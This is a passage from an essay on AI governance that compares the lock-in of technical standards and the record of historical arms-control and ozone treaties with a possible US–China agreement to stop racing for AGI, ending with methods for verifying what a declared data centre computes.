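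Liebowitz and Margolis rejected this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), and they described the Navy report's flaws in *Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996). In the Navy's experiment, fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard became 75% faster, while eighteen who got more training on QWERTY became only 28% faster. But the report measured the two groups' starting speeds differently, which cut the recorded gain on QWERTY by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies and reportedly ran the experiment himself.

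The US government ran its own test in the 1950s. Ten typists practised on the new keyboard for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to match their old QWERTY speed. They then improved more slowly than ten similar typists who practised on QWERTY. The government decided in 1956 to keep QWERTY (Library of Congress, 2023).

David argues that employers didn't retrain their typists because the typists could take the new skill to another job. But if retraining paid for itself in ten days, an employer would have profited even from a typist who left after a month. That no employer did this is good evidence against the Navy's figures. The government test is weaker evidence that QWERTY is the better layout, since it involved only twenty people, all of whom had learned QWERTY first.

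Later research has not settled the dispute. In 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no lock-in to an inferior product in laboratory markets, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), though people in an experiment do not have years of training to give up. Kay found support for David and Arthur in the origins of the layout in *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011), then concluded in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (2013) that QWERTY and its foreign variants were efficient solutions to the problems of their time. These findings are compatible, because a layout that suited the machines of 1873 could have survived for other reasons once those machines were gone.

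Both sides think people can abandon QWERTY. Changing a typewriter's keys cost $5 in the 1930s, and by the 1980s Apple sold a computer with a switch that converted its keyboard to Dvorak's layout. Most people keep QWERTY because they do not expect another layout to be worth the effort of learning it.

### An early leader and an official standard that both lost

Sony launched its Betamax video recorder in 1975, more than a year before the Victor Company of Japan (JVC) introduced the incompatible VHS format. In a model like Arthur's, such a lead should have been a great advantage. Figures from Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom (1992), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics*, show what happened instead:

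| Year | Betamax recorders produced | Betamax share of the two formats |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 20,000 | 100% |
| 1977 | 424,000 | 56% |
| 1978 | 594,000 | 40% |
| 1981 | 3.0 million | 32% |
| 1984 | 6.0 million | 20% |
| 1985 | 3.4 million | 8% |
| 1988 | 148,000 | 0.3% |

The two formats were similar in cost and quality. Cusumano and colleagues attribute the outcome mainly to how each company treated potential partners. Sony began preparing its factories before it asked others to adopt Betamax, and it refused to make recorders for them to sell under their own names. It also turned down Hitachi's request for a licence in 1975. JVC supplied Hitachi and others with finished machines and let partners help develop the format. JVC's parent company, Matsushita, also built more manufacturing capacity than all other Japanese producers combined.

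Playing time mattered too. The first Betamax recorded for one hour and the first VHS for two. In 1977, the American company RCA asked for a machine that could record a football game. Matsushita put 70 engineers on the problem and reached four hours within two months. Other American brands then followed RCA in adopting VHS. Network effects became important later, when people began renting films. Shops stocked more VHS tapes because more customers had VHS machines, which gave new buyers another reason to choose VHS.

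JVC planned its coalition, but the industry never agreed on a common standard. The Japanese trade ministry tried to broker one in 1976, favouring Sony, and failed. The contest lasted about thirteen years, until Sony itself started making VHS recorders in 1988, according to NYU Stern. Sony kept making Betamax recorders in small numbers until 2002. The losing format therefore never became impossible to produce, but most buyers had no reason to choose it.

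In the 1970s, Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn designed TCP/IP, the set of rules by which computers on the Internet exchange data. International standards bodies were developing a rival set called Open Systems Interconnection, or OSI. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), almost every government outside the United States opposed the Internet as a non-standard American technology and preferred OSI. Even the US Department of Defense, which had paid for TCP/IP, planned to move to OSI. By the mid-1980s, OSI's worldwide adoption looked inevitable (Russell, *The Internet That Wasn't*, 2013).

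But TCP/IP already worked, and the American research networks ARPANET, CSNET and NSFNET were using it while the committees were still negotiating much of OSI. In *OSI*, a message to an Internet history mailing list, Chiappa (2013) calls this head start a major reason OSI failed, since people want to join the network where they can reach the most others. Russell, Pelkey and Robbins (2022), in *The Business of Internetworking*, add that start-ups such as Cisco and 3Com were selling equipment to large organisations that needed to connect their computers immediately. The number of computers on the Internet passed 10,000 in 1987, 100,000 in 1989 and a million in 1992.

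The result remained uncertain for longer than these figures suggest. In *OSI* (2013), Crocker, who helped to steer the Internet's standards at the time, recalls that in 1992 an OSI protocol still had a reasonable chance of becoming part of the Internet. From 1990, the US government required federal agencies to specify OSI when buying network equipment, but it dropped the requirement five years later. TCP/IP took about twenty years to win, and nobody, including its designers, planned its victory over the official alternative. An organisation can still build a network on other rules, but it then needs a way to translate between that network and everyone else's.

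### How a cartel moved 13,000 miles of track

American railways began with several gauges because their builders expected to serve only local traffic. Many engineers copied the 4 feet 8½ inches of an early English line, while others chose 5 feet, partly because it was a round number. *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* calculates how much of the continent's network a train could reach from an average starting point without a change of gauge. The share rose from 18% in 1865 to 68% in 1885 and 90% in 1890, and most of the increase after 1885 came from a single conversion in the South.

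*Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) explains why southern railways had not converted their gauge earlier. Where two gauges met, workers had to unload the freight or lift each carriage onto different wheels. A line on the northern edge of the South that converted alone would only have moved this work from its northern end to its southern end. A line in the interior would have cut itself off from its neighbours and gained nothing.

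Two large lines leading north nevertheless converted in 1881 and 1885, which put their southern competitors at a disadvantage. Most of the region's big railways already belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway and Steamship Association, which fixed freight prices. Its members decided in July 1885 to convert together and settled the details the following February. On 31 May and 1 June 1886 they stopped their trains, and workers moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track. The share of southern track compatible with the rest of the country rose from 29% in 1885 to 92% in 1887.

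This standard was fully planned, and the change took less than a year from decision to completion. Gross estimates that it cost at least $1.2 million, or about $31 million in today's money. Fixed prices helped pay for it, because the railways could keep the savings instead of losing them to price competition. On shorter routes, the railways' share of freight between northern ports and southern cities rose from 40% to 56%, at the expense of steamships, but customers did not get lower prices. After 1886, a railway could still have moved its rails back, but it would have lost most of its traffic from other lines.

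The case partly supports both sides of the dispute over path dependence. Accidents in the 1830s shaped the map of gauges for half a century, as Arthur would expect. Once long-distance traffic made the differences expensive, companies found ways to remove them, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect. Private companies could pay one another to convert, or they could merge into larger systems. *The Standardization of Track Gauge* suggests that governments may find this harder and that separate state ownership may be one reason other parts of the world still have several gauges. Russian railways still run on a wider gauge than those of China and most of Europe.

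### How platforms lose their hold

Even a platform with strong network effects can collapse. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* uses Facebook and Myspace to illustrate how a company that gets ahead can go on to dominate, although Myspace was ahead first. News Corporation bought Myspace for $580 million in 2005, and the following year it was briefly the most visited website in the United States. Facebook passed it in the United States in 2009, and News Corporation sold it two years later for about $35 million.

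Myspace had far more users in total, but people mostly cared whether their own friends were there. Facebook opened at one university and then spread to others, so it could reach critical mass on each campus while still small nationally. Joining was free, and people could keep their Myspace accounts until their friends had moved.

Compatibility is another way to move users off an established standard. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that Microsoft's Windows replaced DOS, the company's older operating system, while letting people keep their DOS computers. Switching to an Apple Macintosh would have required new hardware.

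The closest thing AI has to a dominant standard is CUDA, the software platform that Nvidia released in 2007 for programming its chips. Code written for CUDA does not run directly on other companies' chips. Nvidia has spent almost twenty years adding libraries and tools, and many engineers have learned to use them. A cheaper or faster rival chip may still be a poor purchase if a company has to rewrite and retest its software. David found the same dependence between machines and skills in typewriting.

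Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips supplied a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power. That estimate includes the chips Google and Amazon design mainly for their own data centres. Market analysts usually put Nvidia's share of AI chip sales in 2025 at 80% or more, which overstates its hold on AI because many sales figures leave those chips out.

Google largely avoided CUDA by developing its own chips, called TPUs, and the software to program them. It trained Gemini 3, released in November 2025, on TPUs. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to use up to a million of these chips. Anthropic also uses Amazon's Trainium chips, and by then Amazon had installed nearly half a million of them for it in a single group of data centres. Programmers increasingly work in general tools such as PyTorch and JAX, which translate their code for different chips and leave them less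 to rewrite.

The largest developers can also leave CUDA more easily because they spend so much on chips. Suppose it costs $200 million to adapt a company's software to another chip that does the same work for 20% less. A company that spends $100 million a year on chips would need ten years to recover the cost, while one that spends $10 billion would need about five weeks. CUDA therefore binds a university laboratory much more tightly than Google, and only the largest developers can race for AGI.

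Huawei had a different reason to find a way round CUDA, because American export controls prevented Chinese companies from relying on Nvidia. It built its own Ascend chips and a software platform called CANN, which it said in 2025 it would make open source. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training. But Huawei trained a large language model on about 6,000 Ascend chips that year, and Meituan did without American chips in 2026. CUDA made it hard to leave Nvidia, but Chinese companies were willing to try because they risked losing access to its chips.

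### Why a race differs from a standard

The southern railways agreed on both a common gauge and common prices, and the price agreement needed far more enforcement. Once every line had converted, no railway wanted to change its gauge back, because it would have lost traffic. But each could win traffic by secretly charging less than the agreed price. The cartel's first attempt to share out revenue failed when members refused to pay what they owed. It then made them deposit 20% of their revenue in advance, placed agents at stations to record traffic and audited their accounts. If a railway undercut the agreed prices, the cartel cut its own prices to ruinous levels until the offender gave in. After Congress outlawed such combinations in 1890, the cartel gradually fell apart and was gone by 1897, but the common gauge survived.

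An agreement to hold back AI is like the gauge agreement if a country would lose by racing alone. The main difficulty is then getting everyone to change course together, which the railways did by holding two meetings and setting a date. If a country would gain by racing alone, the agreement is more like the price agreement, because its members always have a reason to cheat.

In Arthur's example, every new user of A makes A harder to leave. A pause does not automatically become harder to leave as more developers join, because a developer that breaks it has fewer rivals to beat and may be more likely to win. Wider participation can help in other ways, such as reassuring each party about the others or putting more countries behind a punishment, but members have to arrange those benefits deliberately.

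None of the four historical standards made leaving physically impossible. People stayed because leaving would have made them worse off, usually by a modest amount of money or convenience. A government that expected superintelligence to decide its country's future would accept much larger losses than a typist or a railway company would. China has already accepted slower progress and a difficult change of software rather than depend on American chips.

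### What could make leaving costly for a state

An agreement could still copy one feature of successful standards by giving members a valuable benefit that they would lose by racing. In the prisoner's dilemma table used earlier, a country gets 7 by racing alone and 6 by holding back. If it would also lose a benefit worth more than 1 by racing, it would do better to hold back as long as its rival did. This would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. To bind a state, however, the loss would have to be larger than whatever the state hoped to win and come soon enough to affect its decision.

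Another possible benefit is shared infrastructure. Members could run their most important AI services in jointly owned data centres and come to depend on them, much as southern railways came to depend on traffic from the rest of the country. This would bind a state only if it could not seize the data centres on its own territory and had too little computing power elsewhere to race. A data centre inside the United States would give the American government little reason to stay, because it could seize the centre and keep using it. Placing the equipment in a third country would solve this problem, but each member would then have to trust the host not to change sides.

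The AI industry already depends on very few companies for its most advanced chips. But a supplier can bind only those customers it is willing and able to cut off. Nvidia is an American company, so dependence on it gives the American government power over China but gives China no comparable power. To restrain both countries, a supplier would have to be able to refuse either government, including the one whose laws it must obey. Its customers would also have to lack a substitute. Each threat to cut them off gives them another reason to develop one, as Huawei's progress shows, and the chips they have already bought keep working for years.

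A common pool of models might work better for countries that are not in the lead. Members would have access to better AI systems than they could build alone, and a country that started racing would lose that access. Stafford and Trager's pact relies on a similar exchange, in which the leader keeps handing over older discoveries while the laggard does no research. The pool would have to offer its models as a remote service, because a country that had received the weights could leave and keep using them. Even remote access might help a country prepare for a race if the models could do AI research. The country that contributed the best models would also lose little by leaving, since it could take its own work with it.

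Each of these arrangements also weakens as AGI approaches, as the threat of retaliation does. A country that leaves loses future services, chips and models but keeps much of what it already has. If it expects its next training run to succeed, it may not expect to need the shared benefits again.

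## Has an agreement ever put a dangerous technology out of reach?

Unlike railway gauges, some technologies have frightened governments enough that they tried to control them. Since 1945 these have included nuclear weapons, germ weapons and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The first attempt, to control nuclear weapons, came closest to technical exclusion.

### The plan to own every dangerous step

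In January 1946 the American Secretary of State appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to work out how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, led the committee's five consultants, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their report, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), set out what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan.

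The consultants first tried to design a system of inspections and gave up. A bomb needs either uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, or plutonium, which reactors make from uranium. Peaceful and military programmes use the same mines and plants for most of the process, so inspectors would have to work out what the owners intended. A single plant for separating uranium-235 would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to understand the technology as well as the people trying to deceive them did, and the consultants doubted that good scientists would want such dreary work.

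They proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the world's uranium and run every dangerous operation itself, from mining to research on explosives. Countries could still use radioactive materials in medicine, small research reactors and some power stations. This would make inspection much simpler, because any uranium mine outside the Authority's control would be illegal. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory.

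All this depended on uranium being indispensable, and the consultants admitted that control would be vastly harder if clay or iron could do the same job. They were right that uranium was indispensable. The hydrogen bomb, which the United States tested in 1952, gets energy from fusing light atoms, a process the consultants thought people might never reproduce on Earth. But it still needs a uranium or plutonium explosion to set it off.

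The power stations would use "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would make by mixing uranium-235 or plutonium with another form of the same element. The mixture could run a reactor but could not readily make a bomb, because ordinary chemistry cannot separate the two forms. The consultants estimated that a country that seized the fuel from one station might need two or three years to turn it into a few weapons. Arms-control experts now call this delay breakout time, the time from the start of a violation until it yields a dangerous capability.

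Newspaper readers took denaturing for a complete solution, and within two weeks twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, corrected them in a press release, the US Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). A country could reverse denaturing by building separation plants and processing the material, which would probably take one to three years, or only months if it already had the plants. The scientists therefore warned against counting on even one year without good assurance that no hidden plants existed. Denaturing was supposed to reduce the need for inspection, but its value depended on inspectors being able to find secret plants.

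Zaidi and Dafoe write in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that denaturing is not technically possible. That is fair for plutonium, since even plutonium from ordinary nuclear power stations can make a bomb, but it is too strong for uranium. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium containing 3–5% uranium-235, which can't be used in a bomb without further enrichment.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

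President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch first changed it to leave mining with private companies and to punish violators swiftly, with no Security Council veto over the punishment. The first step would be a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States would keep its bombs until later. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and that Washington was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue.

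The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had atomic weapons, so each side was asking the other to give up its advantage first.

At the end of December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked them. Time's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles* reported that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had also disliked American inflexibility. But a more flexible offer would probably have failed too. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he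 was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined". Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its survival, because it would have revealed Soviet weaknesses to a rival that already had the bomb.

American officials also saw little need to compromise, because many believed that the Soviet Union lacked the means to catch up. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets had too little high-grade uranium and could not quickly learn to use poorer ore. He was in effect claiming that the shortage of one input would keep them from building a bomb. They tested their first in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

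### Why only nine countries have the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and had reason to stress the worst case, so comparing his warning with the outcome probably overstates what later agreements achieved. Still, dozens of countries have had the industry to build a bomb but have not built one.

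The main agreement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep theirs, though they promise to negotiate disarmament.

The scarcity of bomb-grade material slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but didn't prevent it. Uranium ore is fairly common, but enriching it or making plutonium is hard. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan. Despite export controls, Pakistan could enrich uranium for a bomb within about a decade.

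Nuclear inspections worked better at sites governments had declared than elsewhere. Iraq passed its inspections in the 1980s while running a secret enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites, but only in countries that accepted those powers. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

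Alliances may have mattered more. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could all have built nuclear weapons, but American protection gave them a substitute. The United States could also threaten to withdraw that protection, as it did in the 1970s to make South Korea abandon a secret nuclear weapons programme. It put similar pressure on Taiwan.

Military force has a mixed record at stopping nuclear programs. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Syria is not known to have tried again, but Iraq responded by expanding its nuclear work and continuing it in secret.

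Nobody can say how much each of these contributed, because the same countries often faced several at once. South Korea, for example, had an American guarantee, American threats and IAEA inspectors. A newspaper account reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* described the vote on Baruch's plan as a historic agreement, but control arrived only two decades later and in a much weaker form. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports one explanation from Boudreaux and colleagues, that the NPT became possible once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

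The NPT therefore restrained countries without nuclear weapons but not the two superpowers, which went on to build tens of thousands of warheads each. By analogy, the United States and China might well agree to keep dangerous AI away from other countries, but the NPT gives much less reason to expect them to stop racing each other.

### How the Montreal Protocol made joining pay

In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to limit CFCs, gases that were used in refrigerators and spray cans and were destroying the ozone layer. Every country eventually joined, and CFC production has almost ended. Scott Barrett, the economist whose climate experiments appeared earlier, has spent much of his career explaining why this treaty succeeded where others did not.

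*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no outside authority can enforce a treaty between states. A simple example shows why treaties usually fail without one. Suppose that each of 100 countries can cut pollution at a cost of 2.5 to itself, and that each cut is worth 1 to every country, including the one that makes it. No country would cut alone. Three countries can form a stable treaty, because each gains 3 and pays 2.5, and if one left, the other two would have no reason to continue. But a fourth member would do better by leaving, since it would save 2.5 and lose only 1. The treaty therefore stays at three members, each better off by 0.5, although every country would be better off by 97.5 if all 100 took part.

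The Montreal Protocol changed these incentives by restricting trade in CFCs, and in products containing them, between members and non-members. Suppose now that trading these goods with any one other country is worth 0.1, and that joining costs 2, after counting the benefit to the country's own ozone layer. Members and non-members can each trade only among themselves. If 59 others have joined, a country gets 3.9 by joining and 4.0 by staying out. If 60 have joined, it gets 4.0 by joining and 3.9 by staying out. Each further member makes joining more attractive for the rest, much as in markets with critical mass.

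According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, India had planned to expand its CFC production but joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992 as its export market shrank and members offered to help pay for the change. Such payments and substitutes both lower the threshold. If they cut the cost of joining from 2 to 0.5, the threshold in the example falls from 60 countries to 53. Chemical companies were already developing substitutes for CFCs during the negotiations.

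Members also had a reason to carry out the threat of trade restrictions. Free trade would have let CFC production move to countries outside the treaty, according to lecture slides on Barrett's work from Ruhr University Bochum (2021). The restrictions therefore protected members' own efforts as well as punishing outsiders. According to the OECD, the treaty also had a procedure for tightening its limits over time. Any limit on AI training would need a similar procedure.

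Some economists doubt that the treaty changed much, since a voluntary agreement may only record what countries would have done anyway. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, tested this by comparing expected CFC emissions with and without cooperation, and concluded that the treaty had a real effect.

The Montreal Protocol is the best historical case of a coordination threshold. Once enough countries had joined, the others gained nothing by staying out. Companies could still make CFCs, however, and some did. In the 2010s, factories in eastern China secretly produced one of the banned gases until scientists detected it in the air.

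The same example shows how hard it would be to do this for AI. Trade in the restricted goods is worth at most 9.9 to any country, so a country that would give up more than 9.9 by joining would stay out even if all 99 others had joined. Few governments thought refrigerator gases would decide their country's future, but some may think that about AI.

### Three agreements that did not hold

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and possession of germ weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and then built the largest germ-weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that officially did civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin,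 admitted the truth in 1992. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and neither government could have proved that it was complying because there was no means of checking.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, had far better verification. NPR's *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no limits* (2026) describes inspections of missile, bomber and submarine bases and more than 25,000 notifications about the movement of weapons. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia stopped the inspections and data exchanges in 2023, but both governments said they were still keeping to the limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). They had little reason to exceed them, because a few hundred more warheads add little when each side can already destroy the other.

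The New START treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep its main limits for another year, but President Trump gave no formal answer and said he wanted a better deal that included China. Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* reported that China refused to negotiate because it had about 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States had about 4,000 each. Six months after the treaty expired, there was still no dialogue on new limits, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported that the three countries' presidents met in Shenzhen in November and agreed that nuclear risks should be reduced (Blinova (2026), *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), which is much weaker than agreeing to limit warheads.

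The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 was designed to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb. Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and about two thirds of its centrifuges, which raised its breakout time from two or three months to about a year. In exchange, other countries lifted sanctions. IAEA inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits, but Trump withdrew the United States in 2018 and restored US sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to the level used in weapons.

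Verification could not save the deal, because the party that left had no hidden violation to detect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which discusses a proposed AI agreement between the United States and China, argues that such agreements eventually lapse, so the two countries should plan to finish what they need the agreement for within a decade or two.

### What separates the successes from the failures

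Five features help to compare these cases with a possible agreement to stop racing for AGI:

| Agreement | Scarce input | Visible activity | Available substitute | Capable parties | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Uranium, less scarce than Groves believed | Large plants, but in a closed country | None | A few | Very large |
| NPT | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Partly | Allied protection | Dozens | Large for threatened states, small for many others |
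| Montreal Protocol | None | Yes, through measurements of the air | Other chemicals | Many | Small |
| Biological Weapons Convention | None | Hardly | Nuclear weapons, for some states | Dozens | Uncertain |
| New START | Missiles, submarines and bombers | Yes | Not needed | Two | Small |
| Iran deal | Enriched uranium | Yes | Sanctions relief and civilian nuclear power | One | Large |
| AGI agreement | Advanced chips | Large data centres, but not what they compute | Less capable AI | Two, perhaps a few more | Possibly decisive |

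Six cases cannot prove much, especially since the features tend to occur together. But a scarce input was not necessary for success, since the Montreal Protocol worked without one, nor was it sufficient, since the Baruch Plan was built around one and failed. How much a country could gain by cheating fits the outcomes better. Countries kept to limits for long periods when breaking them would have brought little, and the Soviet Union refused to consider limits that left its rival with a decisive weapon.

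An AGI agreement looks most like the Baruch Plan in that respect. It would be easier in one way, because the United States and China both have working AI industries and neither would have to accept the other's monopoly. The small number of capable parties should also help, though New START had only two parties, and the United States cited the absence of a third as one reason for letting it expire.

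### Is compute the new uranium?

Many proposals for controlling AI borrow from nuclear agreements. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares AI training to uranium enrichment. Both need a hard-to-produce input that governments could regulate, and both take place at sites large enough to detect. The paper's example is a 960-megawatt Amazon data centre next to a nuclear power station. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the NPT and the treaty banning chemical weapons as the strongest precedents for binding limits on AI.

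In one respect, compute is easier to control than uranium. Groves was wrong because the Soviet Union could find more ore and learn to process it. Advanced chips have to be manufactured, and a new chip industry takes years to build, although *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that American export controls give others a reason to build one.

The first problem with comparing compute to uranium is that no fixed amount of compute corresponds to a given level of AI, because better algorithms reduce the amount needed. Physics determines how much uranium a bomb needs, and the IAEA has long used 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as its benchmark for one weapon.

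The products differ as well. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it is a reusable machine. The counterpart of enriched uranium is the trained model. Stealing 25 kilograms of enriched uranium provides enough for about one bomb, and the owner can discover that it is missing, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place and can make any number of further copies.

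Inspectors can also check uranium more easily than AI chips. Uranium fuel for most nuclear power stations contains less than 5% uranium-235, while uranium for weapons usually contains about 90%, and instruments can measure the difference. But a chip used for training looks the same as one used for inference.

The most serious difference between nuclear weapons and AI is how much a country gains by having more. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons lose much of their value once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack. That is why the United States and Russia could accept a limit of 1,550 warheads. AI has no obvious point at which further progress becomes less valuable in this way, and companies earn money from each improvement.

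In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from a 2018 workshop, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues also expected an AGI race to be harder to manage than the nuclear one. They cited the profits from AI, the difficulty of monitoring it and the falling cost of development, which they thought was removing the need for expensive server farms. Frontier training is now so expensive that the last reason looks much weaker, and the comparison with uranium is stronger than it was in 2018.

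Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and argues that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it shows which policies will not carry over. Denaturing partly carries over. The 1946 scientists concluded that denaturing could delay a determined country but not stop it, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that limits on compute may likewise affect when dangerous capabilities spread rather than whether they do. The scientists could estimate the delay at one to three years because they had built such plants and knew what a violator would have to do.

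## Can rivals check what a known data centre is doing?

AI chips look the same in training and inference, so inspectors need another way to tell what a data centre is doing. Suppose the United States and China adopt the limits proposed by Scher and colleagues, and the United States declares a data centre in Texas with 100,000 H100s. The owner says the chips only serve customers. Chinese inspectors have to confirm this without seeing the model's weights, the owner's code or the customers' messages. Neither government will trust equipment supplied by the other, because a monitor built in China might pass American secrets to Beijing, and one built in America might report whatever Washington wanted.

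The check also has to be precise. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the upper limit in that proposal, in about seven hours. That is roughly 1% of what the site can do in a month, so inspectors who could account for 95% of the chips' work that month could still miss five forbidden runs. A limit as high as Grok 4's training run would be much easier to check, because a run that large would occupy the whole site for months.

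### What inspectors have to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four questions:

- Is the owner's account of its declared work accurate?
- Does the declared work comply with the rules?
- Did the known site do any work that the owner left out?
- Does the owner have other sites that it has not declared?

An owner who wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to discover. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 99% of the time but a hidden site only 40% of the time, the owner will use a hidden site and face a 40% risk of being caught. Better checks on declarations do not change that risk. Finding hidden sites requires other techniques, such as tracing chips from the factory.

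Baker and colleagues aim to catch violations that use thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 1.6×10²⁵ FLOP, which is 16 times Scher and colleagues' upper limit. Governments that wanted a limit that low would need more precise checks than Baker and colleagues set out to provide.

### Inspectors, cameras and staff

The simplest method is to send inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe international inspectors who would count a site's chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras to make sure no chips leave. Governments could start almost immediately, according to the *Summary* of that paper by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published both. Inspectors and cameras can establish that the chips are where the owner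 says they are, but not what the chips are computing. The main drawback is political, because companies and governments would have to let foreign officials into some of their most sensitive buildings.

Employees can reveal violations that cameras miss. Baker and colleagues recommend interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, which need no new technology and can expose any kind of violation. How well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. Talking to foreign inspectors would also be much riskier for an engineer in an authoritarian state.

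### Measuring power and network traffic

Data centres already meter their electricity, and large training runs draw a lot of power for weeks. A meter can show whether chips are busy, but it cannot alone distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as a climate simulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes software that combines power use with network traffic and chip activity. It recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model in cooperative conditions, but researchers have not systematically tested it against owners who try to disguise their work. No one has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. If 5% of non-training jobs were mistaken for training, a site running 10,000 of them a month would set off 500 false alarms.

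Power meters may be more useful for estimating how much computing a site has done in total. Inspectors would subtract the declared work they had verified from that estimate to see how much computing remained unexplained. To do this, they would need to know how much power each kind of work should use, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

Network traffic contains far more information. A network tap is a device that copies the data passing through a cable. Inspectors who could read the copies would learn the owner's secrets, so Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose giving them only hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data. Nobody can work back from the hash to the data, but changing even one character produces a different hash. The system would work in four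 steps:

1. A device at the edge of the data centre calculates hashes of the data entering and leaving, and sends only the hashes to the inspectors.
2. The owner stores the original data.
3. The inspectors later choose some of the hashes and ask for the data behind them.
4. The owner sends that data to a sealed computing facility, which checks that it matches the hashes and complies with the rules, then reports only the result.

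The owner cannot rewrite its records afterwards, because the new data would not match the old hashes. An optical splitter in the outgoing cable gives the owner a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the owner can check that the device is not leaking secrets. Each side therefore needs to trust only its own processors and some simple optical parts. Guards or cameras still have to make sure that the building has no other outside connection.

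A tap at the edge of the data centre makes it hard to get a secretly trained model, or the model's answers, out of the building, but it does not directly detect the training run. Taps on the cables between chips could reveal the run, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates.

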